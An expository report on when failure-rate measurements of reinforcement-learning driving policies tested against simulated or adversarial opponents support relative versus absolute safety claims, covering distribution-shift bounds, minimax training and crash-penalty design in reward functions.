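# Relative and absolute safety claims for learned agents that share a scene with adaptive agents

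## The setting and the two kinds of safety claim

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for what follows, and changes its behaviour to raise the score. Engineers use it to train programs that control simulated robots, play board games and drive cars. In many of these uses, the program shares a scene with others who also make decisions, such as human drivers, pedestrians or a rival player, and whether it fails depends partly on what they do.

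Developers test such a program by putting it among simulated opponents and counting failures. They can use the count to support a relative or an absolute claim. A relative claim is that a new program fails less often than an old one against those opponents. An absolute claim is an upper limit on one program's failures, such as that it will crash on fewer than a stated number of trips in real traffic, or that no opponent of a certain kind can make it fail more often than a stated rate. Two programs and a simulator are enough to support a relative claim, but an absolute claim also requires knowing something about opponents that may never have appeared in the simulator.

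### A merge in traffic

A car on a motorway slip road has a few seconds to match the speed of the traffic, find a gap in the nearest lane and move into it before the slip road ends. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) groups ramp merging with intersections and roundabouts as tasks in which the future paths of several vehicles overlap. Whether a gap is big enough depends partly on the driver behind it, who can brake to widen it or accelerate to close it.

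The merging car is the ego agent, the one whose safety is in question. Every other decision-maker in the scene is an opponent, whether or not it is hostile. The ego agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. For example, in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Every tenth of a second, the policy takes in the positions and speeds of up to 63 nearby objects, the layout of up to 200 pieces of road, and some facts about the car itself. It returns one of seven accelerations and one of thirteen steering angles.

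An untrained policy can't safely practise on a public road, so it learns in a simulator, a program that computes where every vehicle will be a moment later. One run of the simulator, from a starting situation to a stopping point, is called an episode. In the Tartu experiments, an episode lasts 20, 30 or 40 seconds. After each step, the simulator also gives a reward, a numerical score for what just happened. A Tartu car gains 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches on its route and loses C(1 + 0.1v) points for hitting another vehicle, where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a weight between 0 and 1. In a collision at 20 metres per second, the car loses 3 points if C is 1, as much as it gains from twelve waypoints, and almost nothing if C is near 0.

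Mathematicians model a scene like this as a Markov game, or stochastic game. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the game as a set of agents, a set of states, a list of actions and a reward function for each agent, a distribution over starting states, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and the actions of *all* the agents. When the ego car accelerates, the merge succeeds if the driver behind the gap brakes, but the cars may collide if that driver also accelerates.

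With one opponent, the world as the ego agent meets it follows this rule:

P_ego(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, a, b) · σ(b | s)

Here s is the present state, s′ is the next state, a is the ego agent's action, b is the opponent's action and σ is the opponent's policy. P on the right describes the physics of the road. Because the sum includes σ, changing the opponent's policy changes the ego agent's environment, even if the road, the cars and the laws of motion stay the same. Li and colleagues report that most reinforcement-learning studies of driving make the ego vehicle the only learner and treat the surrounding vehicles as part of the environment. This simplification is convenient while σ stays the same, but it makes it easy to forget that test results depend on σ.

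### How the policy learns

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode. Training starts with a policy that acts more or less at random, runs it through many episodes, and makes the actions that higher reward tended to follow more likely. Unlike in imitation learning, where a policy copies recorded experts, no teacher supplies the correct action. The expected sum is an average over everything that varies between episodes: the starting positions, the policy's random choices, and the opponents. The training distribution, μ, is the mix of opponents and starting situations from which training episodes are drawn. Training raises an average under μ, so situations that μ rarely produces have little weight.

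Much of the driving work uses one algorithm, proximal policy optimisation or PPO, which comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Many copies of the simulator run the current policy for a fixed number of steps and record the results. For each recorded action the algorithm estimates an advantage Â, which is how much better things went than a second network, the value function, had predicted from that state. It then adjusts the policy to make actions with positive advantage likelier and actions with negative advantage rarer. The adjustment has a limit. Let r be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

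min( r·Â, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Â )

where clip holds r between the two bounds and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose the old policy braked in some state with probability 0.10 and braking turned out well. The objective then improves as that probability rises to 0.12, and gains nothing from going further. The algorithm makes several passes through the recorded steps in small portions, known as mini-batches, before it collects a fresh set with the updated policy. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all. Clipping keeps the learning stable. It has no bearing on whether the finished policy is safe on a road.

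### Who drives the other cars

Somebody has to decide what the opponents in the simulator do, and three answers are common.

The simplest is log replay, in which every other vehicle repeats a movement that sensors recorded on a real road. The movements are realistic, but they do not respond to the ego agent. If the ego car merges two seconds later than the human driver did in the recording, the car behind may drive into it.

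A second answer is a formula. The Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, comes from physicists who wanted to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways: Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. It sets a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car in front, and the rate Δv at which it is closing that gap:

dv/dt = a [ 1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (d/s)² ], with d = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

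The car accelerates towards its desired speed v₀ at a rate of at most a, and brakes as the gap shrinks below the desired gap d. The desired gap combines a standstill distance s₀, a time headway T and a term that grows with closing speed and is scaled by a comfortable braking rate b. The closing-speed term prevents accidents, but only in the setting the model was designed for, a single lane with no lane changes. The original formula has no term for a car on a slip road, so an IDM driver makes no room for a merging car until that car is in front of it.

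Driving benchmarks add steering to the formula, and the guarantee no longer holds. In the benchmark nuPlan, IDM cars follow the centre of the lane, while in Waymax, a simulator built on recorded scenes, they follow the path a human drove. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) examined all 187 collisions of their policy in 44,097 Waymax scenarios and attributed 55.6% to unavoidable behaviour by the IDM traffic, such as swerving directly into the ego car.

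In self-play, the third method, copies of the learning policy also control the other agents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained this way with a simulator named GigaFlow, which puts up to 150 road users in one world and runs them all from a single network. Each agent gets its own random weights on the reward terms, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the flow of traffic. A full run covers 1.6 billion simulated kilometres and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The other agents improve along with the ego agent, so μ changes during training.

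### Three things people call "adaptive"

A car that brakes when the ego car cuts in is adapting in the everyday sense. Its actions change, but the same rule produces them in every episode. An IDM car adapts only in this way, and a replayed car does not adapt at all.

An agent learns when its policy changes. A self-play copy, or an adversary (an opponent chosen or trained to make the ego agent fail), changes its policy between training rounds. Other road users may keep changing their policies after a developer releases the finished ego policy. For example, human drivers might discover over some months that a certain make of automated car always gives way, and begin to cut in on it.

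These differ in practice, and people most often confuse them when the adversary learned during training. For example, a developer trains an ego policy and an adversary side by side for millions of steps, stops training both, and then counts failures over a thousand episodes. The adversary's policy does not change during those episodes, so it is a fixed opponent, like IDM traffic. It would be wrong to say the ego policy was "tested against an adaptive adversary", because the adversary adapted only during training.

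An experiment in simulated robotics shows the steps. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used a game in which one humanoid robot tries to run past another to a finish line. They froze a runner that other researchers had trained by self-play, then used PPO to train a new blocker against it. Freezing the runner turns the two-player Markov game into a problem with one learner, because the runner's policy becomes part of the environment, just as σ did in the merge. The blocker trained for less than 3% as many timesteps as the runner had. The researchers then fixed both policies and played them against each other. The new blocker won 86% of games without ever standing up, compared with 47% for the runner's usual opponent. In this report's terms, the blocker was an adaptive opponent during training and a fixed one during evaluation. The researchers justify freezing the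 runner on the grounds that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then stop changing it.

### Failure rates and what one can claim from them

F(π, μ) is the probability that policy π fails in an episode drawn from the opponent distribution μ. We can estimate it simply by running many episodes and dividing the number of failures by the number of episodes.

The failure rate depends on both arguments and on the definition of "fails". Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged five of the 187 Waymax collisions to be avoidable and the fault of their policy. The failure rate over the same episodes is 0.42% if every collision counts and 0.011% if only those five do.

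μ covers starting situations as well as opponents. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) compared a self-play PPO policy with a rule-based planner, using IDM traffic throughout. They scored each out of 100 for completing the drive well without an at-fault collision. Changing only the scenes changed which one scored higher. On a thousand scenes they selected for heavy interaction, PPO scored 45 and the rule-based planner 24, while on a thousand scenes drawn at random, PPO scored 58 and the planner 64.

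A relative claim has the form F(π_B, μ) < F(π_A, μ) for a named μ. An absolute claim can take either of two forms. The first bounds the rate in deployment, F(π, ν) ≤ c, where ν is the distribution of opponents and situations the policy will meet in use and c is a stated number. The second requires F(π, σ) ≤ c for every opponent σ in a named set, such as all drivers who obey the speed limit and brake no harder than a given rate.

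The bound over a class is the stronger form. If every opponent in deployment belongs to the class and the starting situations are the same, the bound also applies to the deployment rate, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. But a low deployment rate does not guarantee a low worst case. An opponent who appears in one episode out of 10,000 and causes a crash every time adds only 0.0001 to the deployment rate, yet any class that contains this opponent has a worst case of 1.

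Some published figures sound absolute but take neither the relative nor the absolute form. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that their policy averages 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. This sounds absolute because it is a rate rather than a comparison. But the years are simulated, and Sisask and colleagues describe the other road users in the test as further instances of self-play. The figure therefore estimates F(π, μ) for that traffic. Using it to estimate F(π, ν) requires a further argument that real traffic resembles the simulated traffic in the ways that cause crashes.

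The following example uses invented failure rates to show the difference. Suppose a developer has a baseline merging policy, A, and trains a new one, B, against an adversary that speeds up to close the gap. The developer then measures how often each policy fails against that adversary, against ordinary traffic, and against a new adversary trained afterwards. The results form a cross-play matrix, a table with a row for each ego policy and a column for each opponent type.

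| Policy | Training adversary | Ordinary traffic | New adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline A | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Policy B | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.70 |

The claim that B halves failures is true only in the first column. B fails 1.5 times as often as A in ordinary traffic and 1.4 times as often against the new adversary. A report that printed only the first column would have correct numbers but omit both of these results.

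Which policy the developer should release depends on ν, which the table does not contain. Suppose deployment consists of ordinary traffic plus a share w of episodes with drivers exactly like the training adversary. A's failure rate is then 0.40w + 0.02(1 − w) and B's is 0.20w + 0.03(1 − w), so B fails less often only if w exceeds 1/21, a little under 5%. If w is 1%, A fails in 2.4% of episodes and B in 3.2%. If the developer instead wants a bound over a class of drivers that includes all three opponents, B's bound can be no lower than 0.70. It may well be higher, since such a class usually has more than three members.

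Experiments have shown such reversals. Gleave and colleagues also tested a "masked" runner, which received a fixed, typical value in place of its opponent's true position. Against the usual blocker, the masked runner lost 78% of games, compared with 47% for the sighted runner. Against the trained adversary, it lost 1%, compared with 86% for the sighted runner.

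## Why a lower failure rate against fixed opponents does not bound the failure rate elsewhere

A merging policy, B, that was trained against an adversary can be unsafe even if it fails less often than the baseline A under the test distribution μ and deployment resembles μ.

The conclusion, F(B, ν) ≤ c, is an absolute claim, so a comparison with A cannot support it. In the invented cross-play matrix, B failed less often than A against the training adversary but still failed in a fifth of the episodes. The developer therefore needs B's own failure rate under μ. The developer must also define "resembles" as a distance between μ and ν that can be converted into extra failures. Finally, the same opponents and starting positions must lead to the same outcomes on the road as in the simulator, which they won't if real tyres grip less than simulated ones.

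With these repairs, the argument is valid and no longer involves policy A. If B fails at a rate f under μ, ν lies within a distance d of μ, the simulator models the physics correctly, and f + d ≤ c, then F(B, ν) ≤ c. A developer who wants to conclude only that B is safer than A in deployment does not need c, but the gap between the two policies' failure rates must then be large compared with d.

### How far a failure rate can move

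The usual distance for this purpose is total variation. TV(μ, ν) is the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ν assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Let x stand for an opponent together with a starting situation, and let p(x) be the probability that policy π fails when it meets x. F(π, μ) is the average of p(x) under μ. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026), a paper on classifiers whose subjects change their behaviour to get a better result, includes a short proof that the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 changes by at most TV(μ, ν) when μ gives way to ν. Since p(x) is such a quantity,

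F(π, ν) ≤ F(π, μ) + TV(μ, ν)

If a policy fails in 2% of test episodes and the total variation distance between the test and deployment distributions is 0.1, it may fail in up to 12% of deployment episodes. The rate reaches 12% if deployment replaces a tenth of the test episodes, all successes, with episodes in which the policy always fails. A developer who knows nothing about the new episodes can't rule this out.

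Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved a similar bound for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). A classifier's error in a new domain is at most the sum of its error in the old domain, twice the total variation distance, and a term for inputs whose correct label differs between the domains. The last term corresponds to the tyres in the driving case, where the same situation has a different outcome.

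For a comparison of two policies, the allowance doubles. The move from μ to ν can raise B's failure rate by TV(μ, ν) and lower A's by the same amount, so B is certain to stay ahead only if

F(A, μ) − F(B, μ) > 2·TV(μ, ν)

B's lead over A is the amount by which B's failure rate is lower. If deployment replaces some episodes in which only A fails with the same number in which only B fails, A's failure rate falls and B's rises, so each percentage point of episodes replaced reduces the lead by two points. *MMLA* (2026), which describes a learning architecture with memory, contains a proof that covers any bounded loss.

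If B halves A's failure rate from 40% to 20%, B remains safer than A under any shift smaller than 0.1. If B halves it from 4% to 2%, the limit is 0.01, and from 0.04% to 0.02% it is 0.0001, or one episode in 10,000. All three results can be reported as "halves the failure rate", but the safer the two policies are, the smaller the shift that could reverse their order.

The factor of two also applies to training. *Beyond Rational Illusion* also shows that the best model for its training distribution can do worse in deployment than the best model for deployment, by up to 2·TV. This guarantee is also relative, so it does not ensure a low failure rate if even the best policy for ν fails often.

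### When deployment reweights the same situations

Adding the whole distance to the failure rate is crude when failures are rare. Often a developer has reason to think that deployment contains the same situations as the test in different proportions. If no situation is more than C times as common under ν as under μ, then each failing situation contributes at most C times as much to the average, and

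F(π, ν) ≤ C·F(π, μ)

If C is 5, a failure rate of 2% can rise to at most 10%, and one of 0.01% to at most 0.05%. A total variation bound would be useless here, because the distance between two such distributions can be as high as 0.8.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, connected this kind of reweighting to conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that is roughly the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes. They proved that if an adversary may make any course of events up to η times as likely, the highest expected cost it can cause equals the conditional value at risk for the worst 1/η of outcomes. Suppose η is 5, a crash costs 1 and anything else costs 0. If a policy crashes in 2% of test episodes, the worst fifth of the episodes contains all the crashes, so the average cost over that fifth is 0.1, which matches the 10% crash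 rate found before.

The limit in this theorem applies to a whole episode, and the ratios at each step multiply. An opponent that is 5% more likely to take certain actions at every step can be 1.05⁹⁰, or about 81, times as likely to produce a particular sequence of 90 actions. Multiplying the 2% failure rate by 81 gives more than 100%, so the resulting bound doesn't rule out any failure rate.

A guarantee that B will still fail less often than A in deployment must limit how much rarer situations can become, as well as how much more common, because A's failures might become rarer. If every situation is between 1/C and C times as common in deployment as in the test, B is certain to keep the lower failure rate only if A's measured failure rate is more than C² times B's. If B's measured rate is half of A's, C must be below about 1.4.

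If μ gives no weight to some behaviour that occurs in deployment, C is infinite. IDM traffic, for example, never includes a driver who speeds up because a car has appeared on the slip road. If 1% of real drivers do this, a million episodes of IDM traffic provide no direct evidence about how B responds to them. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that in prediction tasks, if the training distribution does not cover the target distribution, there may be no way to estimate the target error consistently without further assumptions. C may be infinite even if μ covers every behaviour that occurs in deployment. According to *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), unbounded ratios are quite common, and the true ratio is unknown, so a developer has to estimate it.

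### Small differences over a long episode

A developer might have good evidence that simulated drivers behave almost like real ones. Even if the total variation distance between their action distributions is only 0.01 in every state, the distance between their distributions over whole episodes can be large.

To see why, run an episode twice with the same starting situation and the same random numbers, once with the simulated driver and once with the real one. It is possible to pair the random choices so that, as long as the two runs have been identical, the drivers choose the same action at the next step with probability 0.99. The runs stay identical through 90 steps with probability at least 0.99⁹⁰, which is about 0.4. Identical runs end in the same way, so the outcome can differ only in the remaining cases, and

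TV(episodes) ≤ 1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.6

A 2% failure rate in testing then allows a failure rate of about 62% in deployment. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) used this pairing argument to compare two policies for one agent. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula in the form above for sequences of words. Adding up the distances at each step, as in *Dual-Frontier* (2026), is simpler but gives a looser limit of 0.9.

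The Tartu experiments run at ten decisions a second, so 90 steps last only nine seconds. Tartu episodes last from 20 to 40 seconds, and the same calculation gives 0.87 for the shortest and 0.98 for the longest.

The problem gets worse with more opponents. *Model-based Multi-agent Policy Optimization with Adaptive Opponent-wise Rollouts* (2021) bounds the gap between the reward an agent earns in the real environment and in a learned simulation. The bound includes an error for the model of each opponent, and multiplies the sum of these errors by the number of simulated steps. To keep episodes within 0.01 of each other over 90 steps, a developer needs a difference of about 0.0001 per step for all the opponents combined.

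These figures are upper limits, and in most traffic the failure rate probably changes much less. If a driver three lanes away brakes slightly earlier than the simulated one, the runs no longer match, but the merge goes just as well. But an adversary could save its one unusual action for the moment when it would cause a crash.

### Measuring the distance

All of this assumes that we know TV(μ, ν), which is very hard to estimate. Ben-David and colleagues point out that finite samples cannot give an accurate estimate for arbitrary distributions. *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning* (2020) cites earlier results showing that, without assumptions about structure, the number of samples needed to decide whether two distributions are close or far apart grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outcomes. An opponent who makes one yes-or-no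 choice at each of 90 steps has 2⁹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10²⁷.

The distance can also be large for reasons unrelated to safety. The IDM formula returns one acceleration for a given state. A human driver would almost never choose exactly that value, so the total variation distance between the two is close to 1, even if their accelerations differ by only a hundredth of a metre per second squared. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, likewise call the bound for classifiers uninformative in general, because the distance can be large even when a model transfers well.

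Both groups therefore use a narrower distance that counts only the differences on which models of a given type could disagree. One can estimate a version of it by training a classifier to tell samples of the two distributions apart. If no classifier of the chosen type can do so, the distributions are close by this measure. A developer could try this with simulated and recorded traffic, but the recordings would show how people drive around other people, not around policy B. Ben-David and colleagues' main bound also includes the combined error of the classifier that does best across both domains. Computing that error requires labelled examples from the new domain. They say that their bounds are relative to a benchmark predictor and that absolute bounds would need stronger assumptions.

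### When the inference does hold

If policy B fails no more often than policy A against every opponent from every starting situation, it also fails no more often in any deployment, because a deployment's failure rate is an average over those cases. This condition is hard to meet. A policy that brakes earlier hits fewer cars in front of it, but more cars may hit it from behind. Littman notes in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that many games have no policy that does best against all opponents. In rock, paper, scissors, always playing rock beats scissors but loses to paper. Even if B does meet the condition, the developer has only a relative claim, which doesn't bound B's failure rate.

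A developer can make an absolute claim if independent evidence limits the shift. Suppose traffic surveys show that at least 99% of merges come from exactly the same distribution as the test. If B fails in 2% of test merges, its failure rate across all merges is at most 0.99 × 2% + 1%, or just under 3%, even if it crashes in every merge outside that distribution. This claim depends on the surveys as much as on the test.

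The remaining route needs no distance between μ and ν. Let Σ be a named class of opponents, and consider the minimax problem

min over π of ( max over σ in Σ of F(π, σ) )

The inner maximum is the policy's failure rate against the opponent in Σ that makes it fail most often. The outer minimum selects the policy for which this worst rate is lowest. If that rate is c, the developer can make the absolute claim that the policy's failure rate is at most c against opponents in Σ, however often each one appears in deployment.

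Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) formulated the training of image classifiers this way in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, with Σ as the set of permitted small changes to an image. If the worst-case loss is small, no permitted attack can succeed. They add that it isn't obvious whether anyone can find a good solution in reasonable time, because the searches for the maximum and the minimum can each stop at a point that is only locally optimal. They argue from experiments that the task is manageable in practice.

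If the search over opponents misses the ones that cause the most failures, the reported worst failure rate is too low and the bound may be false. A poor search over policies leaves the developer with a policy whose worst failure rate is higher than necessary, but the bound still holds.

Littman's experiment shows that results against an easy opponent are a poor guide to the worst case. Littman trained four policies to play a simple two-player soccer game on a 4-by-5 grid. Two used Q-learning, which ignores the opponent's choices, and two used minimax-Q, which plans for the opponent's most damaging action. All four won more than 99% of their games against an opponent that moved at random. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The Q-learning policies won no games against their challengers, while the minimax-Q policies won 35% and 37.5%. The game is fair, so a true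 minimax policy would at least break even. Minimax-Q is designed to find such a policy but had not done so after a million steps of training.

### A theorem about future adversaries

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) proves a bound for adversaries that appear only after training. The paper studies adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker computes the alterations against the network that is learning. Tramèr and colleagues also trained on images altered to fool other networks, which were already trained and frozen, so the learning network could not influence how strong those attacks were.

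Let D₁ to D_k be the distributions of images from k such attacks, and let D* be the distribution from a future attacker. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in the class H satisfies

| R̂(h, D_train) − R(h, D*) | ≤ disc(D_train, D*) + 2R_N(H) + O(√(ln(1/δ)/N))

On the left, R̂ is the model's average loss on N training images, and R is its expected loss against the future attacker. R_N(H) measures how well models in the class can fit random noise. Both R_N(H) and the last term shrink towards zero as N grows.

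The discrepancy, disc, does not shrink. For one training attack, it is the largest difference, over all pairs of models, between how often the two models agree on images from that attack and how often they agree on images from the future attack. These values are then averaged over the k training attacks. Tramèr and colleagues explain that the discrepancy is small when models rank in much the same order of robustness against the future attack as against the training attacks. But the developer of policy B was hoping to show this, whereas the theorem assumes it, and checking it requires samples from an attacker who may not exist yet.

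The same form of bound applies to driving if the input is an opponent, a starting situation and the simulator's random numbers, and the loss is 1 for a crash. A developer who trains against 20 frozen drivers can shrink the sampling terms by running more episodes, as far as the budget allows, but the extra episodes don't change the distance between those 20 drivers and a new one.

### Two objections

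If the adversary used in training has solved the inner maximisation, it represents the worst case, and the policy will fail no more often against other road users. But a low failure rate may just mean that the adversary is weak. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits under a fast attack that computes its alteration in a single step. The network's error under this attack was 4.3%, compared with 75.7% for a network without such training. When they added a small random change before the same step, the error rose to 40.6%. Training had lowered the error partly by making the attack choose poor alterations. Training a driving policy against a single adversary can miss the minimax solution too.

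Even a strong adversary is the worst case only among adversaries of the same kind. Tramèr and colleagues also tested a digit classifier that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist small changes to any pixel. Its accuracy stayed above 95% when they rotated the digits by 20 degrees, but fell to 65% when they rotated the digits and then applied a pixel attack. Flipping five random pixels as well brought it below 50%.

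Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues instead that a model needs to be robust only to the shifts one expects to meet in deployment, not to the worst case. Human judgement isn't robust to every adversary either. Somebody could paint mules to look like zebras, but visitors to an ordinary zoo still know that they are looking at zebras. As an example of a shift that does matter, Vandenburgh describes a Covid detector that mistakes SARS for Covid. It works well where SARS is very rare but badly in a hospital with many SARS patients.

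This is a fair reason not to demand a bound over every conceivable driver. But the original argument still fails, because the developer still has to say which shifts to expect and how large they are. Vandenburgh also makes an exception for settings where nobody can secure the inputs and adversaries are likely to be sophisticated. A public road meets the first condition, since nobody can vet the drivers behind a merging car. Most of those drivers are not sophisticated adversaries, although some may change how they drive once they learn what the policy does.

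The target failure rate also affects which shifts count as expected. If the developer promises at most one crash in 10,000 merges, dangerous behaviour that occurs only once in 10,000 merges matters, but someone who watched 3,000 merges to learn what to expect would have a 74% chance of never seeing it.

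## Writing the reward

The developer has to write the reward before any opponent enters the simulator, and this reward determines how much progress makes up for one crash. The developer can easily set that amount without noticing, because it depends on the ratio between the crash penalty and the reward for progress, which may each look reasonable alone.

### How many crashes a reward allows

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out this price for published reward functions. They compare three trips: the car stays parked, it drives well for half the route and then crashes, or it arrives. Almost anyone would rank arriving first and crashing last. Some mixture of arrivals and crashes must then be exactly as good as staying parked. The share of arrivals in that mixture is the indifference point, p. If G is the total reward for a trip,

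G(parked) = p·G(arrival) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

A policy that arrives less often than this scores worse than a car that never moves.

Suppose the reward is 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km route, minus 100 points for a crash. Parking scores 0, arriving scores 10, and crashing halfway scores 5 − 100 = −95. If p is the probability of arriving, driving and parking have the same expected score when 10p = 95(1 − p), which means 9.5 arrivals for every crash. Those arrivals cover 95 km and the crashed trip adds 5 km, so driving breaks even at 100 km per collision. A policy that crashed every 110 km would outscore a parked car. The break-even distance is the crash penalty divided by the points per kilometre, so a developer who wants at least a million kilometres between collisions would have to subtract a million points for each one.

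Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 publications and studied ten in detail, nine of which allowed this calculation. Seven of the nine reward functions gave more points for crashing halfway than for staying parked. One of the nine was for a racing game, which the researchers exempt from real-world standards. Under the most cautious of the nine, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17 and still score as well as a parked car. The drunk drivers' crash rate is roughly estimated by multiplying the collision rate of American drivers of that age by 37, but even a tenfold error would leave a very large gap.

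These results describe what the rewards permit, not how often the trained policies crashed. If a car can avoid a collision without losing progress, even a small penalty is enough to teach it to do so. The size of the penalty matters when safety and progress conflict, as when a merging car could either wait or push in.

A very large crash penalty can prevent a policy from learning to drive. An untrained policy crashes all the time, so if it loses a million points per crash, the quickest improvement it can find is to stop moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. They argue that the true value is part of the task definition and shouldn't depend on how well the current policy drives.

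The indifference test is one of eight sanity checks they propose. Three others also reveal definite faults: hints in the reward that change which policy is best, a ranking of trips that contradicts the one people agree on, and loopholes that a policy can learn to exploit. The remaining four reveal warning signs. The reward may omit an outcome that matters or count one twice, the developer may have tuned it by trial and error, or the published description may be incomplete. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, time step, discounting and conditions for ending an episode.

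All eight research groups that explained their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove satisfactorily. Knox and colleagues warn that such tuning can fit a reward to the setting where the developer tests it, with unknown effects elsewhere. In traffic, that setting includes the other drivers, so a crash penalty that produces careful driving among polite simulated drivers may be too small among impatient ones.

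### What changed after 2021

Later work changed the form of the rewards more than the risk they allow. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that many reward functions penalized every collision equally, whether the car scraped something at low speed or hit a pedestrian at high speed. They also discuss a car stuck behind a stationary obstacle. If the car loses one point per second of waiting and 100 points for a crash, it loses more by waiting over 100 seconds than by driving into the obstacle right away. They call for a framework for validating rewards before training.

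The penalty Sisask and colleagues used in Tartu does rise with speed. Their waypoints are about five seconds apart at the speed limit. At 50 km/h, a car passes 14.4 waypoints per kilometre and earns 3.6 points, and it loses 2.4 points for a crash at that speed under the highest crash weight. By the arithmetic above, gains and losses cancel at roughly one collision every 660 metres.

No competent policy crashes that often. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained their GigaFlow policy with similar reward terms, and it rarely crashes among copies of itself, where cooperation lets it avoid most collisions with little loss of progress. That record doesn't show what the policy would do when avoiding a collision means giving up a lot of progress.

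### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

A reward for arriving comes only at the end of a drive, after hundreds or thousands of actions, and the algorithm must work out which ones helped. To speed up learning, developers often use reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards along the way for behaviour that usually goes with good driving. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed used shaping, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. Shaping can also discourage good driving, as when a penalty for changing lanes deters a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

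One form of shaping avoids this problem. The developer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be the distance covered so far. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number, usually just below 1, by which the algorithm multiplies a reward for each step of delay. Over three steps, the extra rewards add up to

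[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once. If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't choose its starting state, so this amount is the same for every policy, and the extra rewards can't change which policy is best.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy for a single agent. They also proved that any other form of shaping can make a worse policy optimal under the shaped reward, unless the developer knows more about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to shaping rewards that were not potential-based.

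The potential must be zero in the final state, a condition that is easy to overlook and that matters for crashes. If the potential is the number of kilometres covered and γ is 1, a car that crashes after 5 km has collected 5 points of extra reward before the crash. The crash ends the episode, so the potential must drop to zero, and the car loses those 5 points. If the programmer forgets this step, the car keeps the points, and a crash halfway can again score more than staying parked. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) includes the zero in its definition.

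With several learning agents there is usually no single best policy, because the best choice for each depends on the others. Theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, such that no agent can raise its own expected reward by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria. They fix the policies of all agents but one. For the remaining agent, the shaping again adds the same constant to the expected reward of every policy, so its best replies stay the same. This holds for each agent, so the equilibria stay the same too. Lu and colleagues proved that any other form of shaping can change the equilibria of some game.

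The potential must depend on the state alone. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a case in which the extra reward depends on how well another agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does. If each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. A developer who rewards the ego car for the progress of the cars around it may get a more courteous driver, but has changed the game and can't rely on the theorem. The classical guarantee also doesn't cover a potential that changes during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

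A related theorem in *ARMS* (2026) allows a freer change of reward in deterministic games, where the same actions always lead to the same result. A developer can replace an agent's reward with any other that ranks outcomes in the same order, and the equilibria stay the same. Keeping the order is not enough in traffic, where a manoeuvre that usually works can occasionally end in a crash. On the 10 km route, crash penalties of 100 and of a million both rank arriving above parking and parking above crashing, but they lead to opposite decisions about such a manoeuvre.

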